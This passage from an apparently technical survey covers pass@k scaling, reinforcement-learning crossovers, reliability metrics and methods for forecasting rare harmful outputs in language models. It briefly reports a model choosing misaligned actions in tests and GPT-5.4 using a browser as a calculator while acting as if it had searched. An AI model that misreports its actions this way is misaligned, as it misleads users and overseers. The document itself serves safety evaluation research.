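While a gap remains, inputs can also be hard because their answers cluster tightly around a value the model hasn't learned. If inputs have the same τ and Δ is normally distributed across them with variance v, then p is below x when Δ² exceeds about (2σ²/τ) log(1/x). The probability of this is roughly x^γ, with γ = σ²/(τv). This is a second power-law tail, and its exponent is inversely proportional to the model's squared error. The heavier tail dominates at large k, so the exponent Levi derives is the smaller of b₀ and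 γ.

If b₀ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts cuts the unsolved share by a factor of 1.6. Halving v raises γ to 0.2 and the factor to 2.5. Halving v again raises γ to 0.4 and the factor to 6.3. After that, more training still lowers the curve but no longer steepens it. Levi advises spending on training until γ stops rising, and on extra attempts afterwards.

The plateau can only hold over a limited range of k. The approximation behind Levi's second tail is valid for τ within fixed limits, but a gamma distribution has no upper limit. Averaging over every τ gives a second tail of order exp(−2σ√(log k / v)), which falls more slowly than any power law and so eventually exceeds k^(−b₀), however small v is. For a well-trained model, this may happen only at values of k too large to be used in practice.

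Levi's training results also assume a finite average noise variance, which requires b₀ > 2, but every exponent that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to language models was below 0.5. Levi says the exponent result still holds without this assumption as long as the fitted formula converges to the right one.

Levi checked the prediction on two datasets. In the first, a linear classifier learned to label photographs on which human labellers had disagreed to varying degrees. In the second, a small language model, Flan-T5-small, learned from up to 6,309 worked GSM8K solutions written by a larger model. The exponent rose with N and then levelled off in both. These results support the predicted pattern but are weak evidence about frontier models, and Levi notes that a stronger model might change b₀ itself. The fitted exponents of the Pythia models also rise with model size, which is consistent with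 this pattern if they are true tail exponents.

### Reinforcement learning and the crossover

Levi's learner improves by reducing its error on every kind of input. Developers often improve reasoning models by a different method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems, an automatic checker marks the answers, and training makes successful answers more likely.

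*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the set of problems it can solve.

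Lucky guesses could produce the same crossover. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model whose answers are more varied would benefit more from guessing. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of six, and a seventh problem was too ambiguous to judge. The AIME sample is small, even though guessing matters more on that benchmark.

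*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) repeats the comparison and finds the same crossover, then counts an answer as correct only if another language model also grades the reasoning as sound. The trained model then stays ahead of the base model on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data ended, but shows no improvement on Minerva. Guessing is also a poor explanation for the crossover on code, because a program has to pass every test.

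A crossover doesn't always occur. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what a program should do, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. The final model led the starting model at every k up to 256, where it had solved 96.3% of 300 problems and the starting model 85.7%. It solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, but the final model had only 11 problems left to solve. To overtake it, the starting model would have to solve nearly all of those 33 problems. *AuXSpec* used the same sampling settings as the main experiments by Yue and colleagues, so those settings alone don't create a crossover.

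### When a gain on average means a loss on hard problems

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives conditions under which a crossover must occur. Liu assumes that a language model has a fixed set of solution strategies and picks one at random for each attempt. A problem's p is the average of the strategies' success rates on it, weighted by how often the model picks each strategy. Training multiplies each strategy's weight by an exponential function of its average success over all problems. The weights must add up to 1, so some strategies lose weight.

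Suppose strategy A solves each of 90% of the problems half the time and never solves the rest, while strategy B solves only the remaining 10%, each one time in five.

| | Weight of A | p on common problems | p on rare problems | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 0.45 | 0.02 | 40.7% | 98.7% |
| After training | 99% | 0.495 | 0.002 | 44.6% | 91.8% |

Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 lowers p on at least one problem. For a crossover to occur, the loss must also reach the hardest problems, which it does if only strategies with below-average success can solve them. If a strategy that is gaining weight can also solve the hardest problems, the trained model may stay ahead at every k, as in *AuXSpec*.

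Liu claims to settle whether reinforcement learning can add reasoning ability, but assumes the answer by letting training change only how often a model uses each strategy, not create new strategies or improve existing ones. The theorem explains how a crossover can arise, but whether real training works this way is an empirical question.

In a simpler account, the trained p depends only on the original p, rising for problems above some threshold and falling for those below it. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) fits a version of this to pairs of models and finds that it predicts crossovers two to three times too early. For ProRL, a model given prolonged reinforcement learning, it predicted a crossover at 11 attempts, but the measured curves crossed at 25. A statistical test also rejected the fitted form on nearly all the pairs. One possible reason is that two problems with the same p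 before training can have different values afterward, as they would in Liu's model if they needed different strategies.

### How the training update treats hard problems

The training rule gives hard problems little influence. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each result with the group's average. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) shows that in one version of GRPO, a problem's weight in the update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on that problem. This weight is largest at p = 0.5 and 250 times smaller at p = 0.001. With 16 answers per group, 98% of groups for a problem with p = 0.001 contain no correct answer, and those groups contribute nothing to the update.

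Other weights put more emphasis on hard problems. One rule aimed at pass@8 rewards an answer only if it is the sole success among eight, which gives a weight of 8p(1 − p)^7 that peaks at p = 1/8. Decugis and colleagues also test p(1 − p)^α, which peaks at p = 1/(1 + α), and FADE, which starts with a high α and lowers it as the model improves. FADE also puts more weight on failed answers when the model's outputs become less varied.

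Two models were trained on competition programming problems and tested on 454 problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The last two columns, calculated from the reported success rates, give the exponent of −log(pass@k) between 1 and 10 attempts and between 10 and 100.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | Exponent, 1–10 | Exponent, 10–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before RL | 15.2% | 42.3% | 52.2% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
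| 7B, GRPO | 37.4% | 53.6% | 62.5% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 7B, FADE | 40.7% | 58.0% | 68.2% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 32B, before RL | 37.5% | 54.0% | 69.0% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 32B, GRPO | 62.0% | 76.7% | 83.7% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 32B, FADE | 63.1% | 77.9% | 85.3% | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Reinforcement learning raised pass@100 in every case, though by less than pass@1. For the 7B model, GRPO added 22 points at one attempt and 10 at a hundred. The choice of weights also affected the results, with FADE ending nearly 6 points above GRPO at a hundred attempts. Although the pass@8 rule concentrates on hard problems, it scored slightly below GRPO at a hundred attempts (61.1%) and clearly below it at one (33.8%), probably because most groups have either no success or several, and the model learns nothing from these groups under that rule.

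Decugis and colleagues report that the fitted exponent b fell during training for every method except those with weights based on pass@k. Levi's prediction that training raises the exponent concerns a different quantity, the exponent of the hard tail. For the 7B model trained with GRPO, the whole decline in the table occurs within the first ten attempts, and the exponent between 10 and 100 attempts hardly changes. For the 32B model, training raises the exponent over the first range and lowers it over the second. These results include at most 200 attempts per problem, too few to show either model's true tail exponent.

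The distribution of p on the training problems also became strongly two-peaked, with most problems near p = 0 or p = 1. The peak near 1 matters to anyone who needs a model to succeed every time.

### Succeeding every time

Pass^k is the average of p^k over tasks. When k is large, it depends on the density of tasks near p = 1, because p^k is close to zero for any task whose failure probability, 1 − p, is well above 1/k.

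For a beta distribution,

Pass^k = ∫₀¹ p^k · p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) dp / B(α, β) = B(α + k, β) / B(α, β),

which is the closed form that Tironi and colleagues use. Writing the beta functions as gamma functions gives

Pass^k = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(α)] · [Γ(α + k)/Γ(α + β + k)].

The second ratio approaches k^(−β) as k grows, so Pass^k falls as a power law with exponent β. The parameter α, which sets the tail exponent for pass@k, affects only the constant factor. A small β is good for reliability because it means that many tasks have a failure probability close to zero.

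Suppose two models each have an average success rate of 95%, but p varies across tasks as Beta(19, 1) for the first and Beta(0.95, 0.05) for the second. The table also includes a third model with p = 0.95 on every task.

| Distribution of p | Pass^1 | Pass^10 | Pass^100 | Pass^1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every p = 0.95 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 5 × 10^(−23) |
| Beta(19, 1) | 95% | 66% | 16% | 1.9% |
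| Beta(0.95, 0.05) | 95% | 86% | 77% | 69% |

The Beta(19, 1) model is slightly unreliable on almost every task, and its failure rate is below one in a thousand on only 2% of them. The Beta(0.95, 0.05) model is that reliable on about 70% of tasks, but on about 4% it fails more often than it succeeds. Someone who wants the same few jobs done every day would much prefer the second model, provided they first check that their jobs aren't among the 4%. For 100 different tasks drawn at random and attempted once each, the models are equally good, because both have a 0.95^100, or 0.6%, chance of no failures.

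An evaluator can distinguish the two models without 100 attempts per task. With ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, about 34 tasks would show at least one failure for the first model and about 14 for the second. Estimating β precisely is harder because most of the tasks that determine Pass^1,000 will show no failures. In tests by Tironi and colleagues, a fitted mixture with ten attempts per task estimated Pass^60 about as accurately as the plug-in method did with thirty.

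### When the remaining failures are faulty tasks

In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode about time horizons, David Rein of METR says that benchmark scores usually rise until they reach either 100% or a ceiling set by errors in the benchmark. Near that ceiling, a small uncertainty about how many tasks are faulty creates a large uncertainty about the model's failure rate. A model that scores 95% fails 5% of the time if every task is sound, but it fails only about 1% of the sound tasks if 4% of all tasks reject every correct answer.

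As a model improves, faulty tasks account for a larger share of its failures. Suppose 10 tasks out of 500 are faulty in this way. A model that fails 30% of the sound tasks has about 157 failures, 6% of them due to faulty tasks. A model that fails only 1% of the sound tasks has about 15 failures, two thirds of them due to faulty tasks. For the same reason, an audit that examines only the tasks models usually fail will find a higher error rate than the benchmark has as a whole, so subtracting that rate from 100% doesn't give the benchmark's ceiling.

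Tests that give inconsistent results lower Pass^k more than pass@1. Brown and colleagues found such tests on 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite. If the tests for each of those issues rejected a correct repair 5% of the time, a perfect model's pass@1 would drop by only 0.6 points, but its Pass^100 would drop by 11. An evaluator who fitted a beta distribution to those results would conclude that the model was unreliable on a tenth of its tasks.

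Small benchmarks make the last few percent even harder to interpret. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 very difficult mathematics problems, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points. One disputed answer key can lower a perfect score to 97.7%. Even if a model solved all 43 problems and all were sound, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for similar problems would be 6.7%.

### What a 99% time horizon would require

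In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR points out that some jobs, where mistakes are costly or hard to detect, need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth automating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports only 50% and 80% horizons, based on more than a hundred tasks. According to the note, estimating a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of labels wrong. METR's original suite had about 170 tasks in total.

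METR doesn't derive the figure of 300, but the figure matches a standard calculation. If a model succeeds on all of 300 randomly chosen tasks, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1%. Even 300 tasks are barely enough to distinguish a 99% success rate from 98%. On average, a model with a true success rate of 99% would fail three tasks and one with 98% would fail six, but the second model would still fail three or fewer about 15% of the time. If each range covered one doubling of task length, covering one minute to 17 hours would take ten ranges and 3,000 tasks.

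Repeated attempts can't replace most of those tasks, because they remove only the chance variation within each task. For the Beta(0.95, 0.05) model, differences between tasks account for half the variance in a single-attempt score, so unlimited attempts at the same tasks would reduce the standard error by only 29%. METR asks for diverse tasks for a related reason, since a set of similar tasks might not include the kind that would make the model fail in real use.

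Measuring a 99% success rate requires very accurate labels because so few failures are allowed. In a set of 300 tasks, three faulty ones would account for all the allowed failures. METR gives the example of a benchmark with enough errors to limit every model to a 98% success rate. The estimated 99% time horizon would then be zero for every model, however capable.

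## Forecasting rare failures across many different queries

The elicitation probability p (the chance of a failure in one answer) is practically zero for most new queries, and a test set of ordinary size may contain none of the few queries where it is high.

### The mean is enough, but it is hard to measure

Suppose that n queries come independently from a large population whose mean elicitation probability is m, and that the model answers each once. Each query then has the same chance m of producing a failure, since nobody knows in advance which kind of query it will be. The chance of at least one failure is

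1 − (1 − m)^n.

Two query populations with the same mean failure probability m carry the same risk, however much p varies between queries. Repeated attempts at one fixed task behave differently because they all share the same p. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a failure probability of one in a million. Such a model fails once a day on average, and the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 63%.

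The spread makes m hard to estimate. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 fails half the time and the rest never fail, so m is 1 in 20,000. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of the queries that can fail, yet 100,000 queries in deployment would produce about five failures.

Sampling more answers to the same test queries doesn't solve this. If every query had p = 1 in 20,000, then 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries would produce about five failures, enough for a fair estimate of m. In the population with the rare bad queries, 90% of such tests produce no failures. A test that includes one bad query produces about 50 failures and an estimate of m that is ten times too high.

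If 1,000 different queries produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on m is about 0.3%, or 300 failures per 100,000 queries. Lowering that limit to one failure per 100,000 would take about 300,000 different queries without a failure.

Real queries are not independent either, because people repeat and copy them. If the 100,000 queries were 1,000 different ones sent 100 times each, the average number of failures would still be five. But there would be a 90% chance of no failures, and if there were any, there would usually be about 50.

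### Fitting a line to the worst queries

A developer who cannot test 300,000 queries needs some way to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mainly from Anthropic, use the fact that queries which have not yet produced a failure can still differ in p. They found that the highest values of p rise fairly regularly as the number of queries grows. Their *Gumbel-tail method* has four steps:

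1. Estimate p for each query in the test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value. The reverse formula, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)), always gives a number between 0 and 1, so a forecast can't exceed 100%.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find S, the share of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth highest. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, by least squares.
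4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds has log S = −log n, so it equals −(log n + b)/a, where a is negative. (The paper prints log n − b, which has the wrong sign.)

Here is an invented example with 1,000 test queries, in which the fitted line passes through p = 0.0001% at the tenth highest and p = 0.01% at the highest:

| Share of queries at or above this level | −log p | Score ψ | p |
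|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries, n, adds 0.41 to the score, which multiplies −log p by two thirds. In general, −log p for the worst query falls as a power of n. Brown and colleagues' formula for pass@k has the same form, with attempts in place of queries and the success rate in place of the highest p.

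### What extreme-value theory supports

The name comes from the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, a standard result about maxima. In the version given by *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, if the maximum of n independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as n grows, its limit is a generalised extreme value distribution. The three types in this family are the Gumbel, the Fréchet (which arises from power-law tails) and the Weibull (which arises from quantities with an upper limit).

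Under a Gumbel distribution, the maximum is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)). For large x, the probability that it exceeds x is close to exp(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm is linear in x with slope −1/β. Jones and colleagues argue that the log tail probability of the scores is therefore also linear whenever their maximum tends to a Gumbel.

That argument holds only over short ranges. The maximum of many draws from a normal distribution also tends to a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the normal tail probability keeps bending downwards. One draw in 100 from a standard normal exceeds 2.33, and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. Extending a straight line through those points on a log-probability scale predicts that one in 100,000 exceeds 4.62, but the true level is 4.26.

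The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the Gumbel-tail method to the *log-normal baseline* that Jones and colleagues compare it with. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the test scores, and a normal distribution also satisfies the Gumbel case. They expect a straight line by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls roughly as a power of the computation spent. They suggest that searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. This makes the straight line a reasonable guess that needs testing.

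The method also needs a gradual tail. In the example where 1 query in 10,000 fails half the time, 90% of tests contain only queries with p = 0, so they provide no line to fit. A forecast is possible only if the worst queries in deployment are more extreme cases of something already visible in the test.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the line. One is *worst-query risk*, the highest p among n queries, which they forecast as the level that one query in n exceeds. In the invented example, this level is 1.7% for 100,000 queries.

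*Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. It equals 1/n, where n is the value at which the line reaches the threshold. In the example, about one query in 51,000 has p above 1%.

*Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. Its average over possible sets of queries is 1 − (1 − m)^n. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues draw n random values of p, taking the rarest from the fitted line and the rest from the test set, then calculate the chance of at least one failure from those values.

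Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If the line in the example describes all the queries, m is about 1.3 in a million, and a million queries have a 73% chance of producing at least one failure. Only about one of the million has p above 6.5%. More than 90% of m comes from queries rarer than one in a thousand, and a test of 1,000 queries contains about one of them.

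### Forecasts compared with larger sets of queries

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information. They divided each pool into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared forecasts from the test sets with the values of p in the deployment sets. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. In a second group of experiments, they measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions, using about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model).

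The table gives the mean absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Experiment | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information, aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
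| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 2,500. Larger test sets reduced the error. With 1,000 test queries, the mean error was between 1.2 and 1.5 at every deployment size. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Each pool is large enough for only one split of that size, so there are few forecasts at the longest range.

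The very small errors for misaligned choices don't show that the method works better there, because a forecast of 100% is off by only 0.3 powers of ten when the true p is 50%. When the comparison was restricted to questions on which no test prompt had p above 50%, the Gumbel-tail error rose to 0.19 and the log-normal error to 0.28.

In a safety evaluation, underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal baseline did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as ideal, but the ideal rate for the Gumbel-tail forecast is higher. Even if an evaluator knew the exact level that one query in n exceeds, the worst of n queries would exceed it about 63% of the time, because 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n is about 0.63. At 34%, the Gumbel-tail method therefore clearly tends to forecast too much risk.

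A tail that bends downwards would produce this tendency. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose between two models for generating test queries. They found that the overestimates grew with the length of the extrapolation, which a bend would also produce. The forecasts identified the better model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

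### Ten points determine the forecast

Using only the ten highest scores keeps ordinary queries from distorting the line, but it makes the forecast sensitive to which queries are in the test. If the tail is straight, even the most efficient estimate of its slope from ten points has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the invented example, the score would rise by 0.41 ± 0.14 with each tenfold increase in queries. With the one-in-1,000 level held fixed, changing the slope by one standard error in either direction gives a worst-query forecast of 0.5% to 4.4% for 100,000 queries.

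Forecasts of behaviour frequency can vary far more. On the same line, one query in 2.4 billion has p above 50%. Changing the slope by one standard error gives one in 61 million or one in 3.7 trillion. The published tests don't cover frequencies this low, because their pools of 100,000 queries are too small to measure anything much below one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues measured how much forecasts of behaviour frequency depend on the choice of test set. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved the error, from 0.8 to 0.4 powers of ten. A developer with only one test set can't do this, but could resample its queries to roughly estimate the uncertainty.

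### The proxy for failure

In most of their experiments on dangerous information, Jones and colleagues chose one specific harmful sentence for each topic and computed the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence, rather than the chance of any harmful answer. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of one informative word in the sentence, given the words before it. A single pass through the model gives these probabilities exactly, however small they are. But many other answers would be equally harmful, so the probability of one sentence can be far below the elicitation probability a developer cares about, and the two may rank queries differently.

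They also ran a smaller test with sampled answers. For each topic, they took 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampled 100 or 500 answers to each, and counted the answers containing the informative word. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for using the highest p in the test set. When the highest p was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in deployment, the forecast exceeded 50% three times out of four. This hit rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a method that always predicted more than 50% would score 100%.

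Sampling also introduces an error that exact probabilities avoid. Suppose all 1,000 test queries have p = 0.1% and the evaluator samples 100 answers to each. By chance, about 90 queries will show one failure and about five will show two, so the ten highest estimates will be roughly five at 2% and five at 1%. Extending a line through those points puts the worst of 100,000 queries at about 18%, although every query has p = 0.1%. Sampling new answers to those ten queries would reveal the error.

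### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, a standard technique for rare events. They sample answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the original and altered models, each harmful answer counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures and each harmless one as zero. For example, a harmful answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average of these counts is an unbiased estimate of p for the original model.

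On 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models, the estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate a p of about 1 in 10,000, for which 500 ordinary samples would show no failure 95% of the time. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests with no failures in those samples, so the check doesn't cover values of p far below 1 in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

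Angell and colleagues then tried to predict the worst (highest) p among unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with p at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has p above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They put a random 30% of 7,725 queries in a test set and used it to predict the highest p among the other 70%, and the predictions were good.

This supports the use of elicitation probabilities but doesn't test the Gumbel-tail method. Angell and colleagues used the observed shares directly, so their forecast for any threshold above the highest p in the test set is zero, however large n is. The unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The 7,725 queries also came in groups of 25 closely related ones, and a random split puts members of almost every group in both sets, so predicting entirely new kinds of query would be harder.

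### When the same query always gives the same answer

Elicitation probabilities don't help if the model always gives the same answer to the same query, because every p is then 0 or 1. The problem is then to estimate the share of queries with p = 1. Wu and Hilton studied a small version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare token, on inputs drawn at random from eight artificial distributions. They used three small models with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

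Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. Ordinary sampling would nearly always show no occurrence within that budget. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare token more likely, and weights the results as before.
- *Activation extrapolation* uses the numbers inside the model. One version splits the final internal state into two roughly independent parts, then combines every observed first part with every observed second part. In this way, n real inputs give n² artificial ones.

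Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the splitting method. A simpler kind of activation extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The log-normal baseline in Jones and colleagues' experiments also did poorly. In both cases, a curve fitted to ordinary inputs did not predict extreme ones well.

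Importance sampling still has to find some inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton point out that finding one can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random would give the right probability. They see activation extrapolation as a possible way to handle such cases. Their experiments involved single tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another, so the results don't show that the method would work for realistic failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with adaptive sampling of a model's internal activations.

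When a failure can be more or less severe, an evaluator can work up to the extreme cases in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe results, and generate variants that are at least as severe. They repeat this until they reach the severity of interest, then multiply the shares kept at each stage to estimate the probability of a result that severe. If each stage keeps a tenth, three stages reach events with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

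Eshra and colleagues used this to estimate, in some cases from only 200 evaluations, how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The estimates varied greatly with both the model and the method of generating prompts, so the researchers present them as a common standard for comparing models, not as failure rates in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

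A developer with records of past use can estimate m directly for the more common failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations from earlier models, had a new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in the replies. Their study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI has begun using the method in its pre-release safety review.

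The forecasts were informative but not always better than simply using the previous model's rate. Across 60 combinations of release and type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score over all 20 was no better. It did better in the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer in 8 of them.

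The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, the model would use a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own period of use. They concluded that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real settings, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, the change in users' conversations would have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5.

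That gives some support to Jones and colleagues' assumption that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but it covers only ordinary ChatGPT use across neighbouring releases. People trying to cause failures can change their queries quickly. If a query that fails half the time became known and its share of traffic rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected number of failures in 100,000 queries would rise from 5 to 500. Neither a larger sample of old queries nor a better fit to their tail would predict this increase. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment to account for new queries as they arrive.

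Even if usage stays stable, replaying conversations can't measure the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They propose oversampling the conversations likely to cause failures and correcting for this afterwards, but that works only if the developer has some idea of which conversations those are.

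## Success on long tasks: declining failure rates or mixed difficulty

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human 100 minutes will succeed less often on tasks of 400 minutes. The size of the predicted drop depends on the curve fitted to the model's results. Several curves fit METR's data about equally well, but they predict different success rates for tasks much longer or shorter than the 50% time horizon, and they suggest different reasons for failure.

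### A constant failure rate

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest curve. It assumes a constant *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is λ per minute, measured in the time a skilled human needs, the model completes a t-minute task with probability e^(−λt).

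The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes succeeds on 25% of 200-minute tasks and 6% of 400-minute tasks, because doubling the length squares the success rate. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps that must all succeed, and each minute of work carried the same risk of failure. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks have this structure and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

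Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He drew the exponential curves over METR's charts, judged that they fitted roughly as well as METR's own curves, and asked for a formal comparison.

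Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested exponential decay on 50 problems from an online collection that combines mathematics with programming. They based human time on the five fastest solvers of each problem. For each model, they sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate. Across 22 model configurations, the median R² (the share of variation the line explains) was 0.92. It was 0.994 for GPT-5.4 at its highest setting and 0.47 for GPT-5.1.

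The test is weaker than it appears from those figures. Each line is fitted to at most six points, and Holmes and Schmitt had to drop groups with no successes because zero has no logarithm. For each of the three strongest models, only three or four problems were longer than the fitted 50% horizon, the range where exponential decay differs most from the alternatives.

### A failure rate that declines

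Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard extension of the exponential:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and s sets the time scale. The hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it is constant if κ = 1, rises with length if κ is larger and declines if κ is smaller. With κ = 0.6, the hazard falls to 40% of its previous value for each tenfold increase in length.

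Hamilton's estimate of κ was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but κ was not clearly related to capability. Hamilton warns that the data are limited for estimating two correlated parameters, especially for weak models that fail almost every task.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that his constant-hazard model was probably wrong. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since an extra parameter always improves the fit. What did was that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. (He gives about 0.6 as the usual value for models, the bottom of Hamilton's range.)

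The human figure matches something Ord had noticed in METR's data a year earlier. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours, while a Weibull curve with κ = 0.37 gives 22%. (Ord's essay puts the constant-hazard figure for 12 hours at 6.25%, which is actually the figure for 6 hours.)

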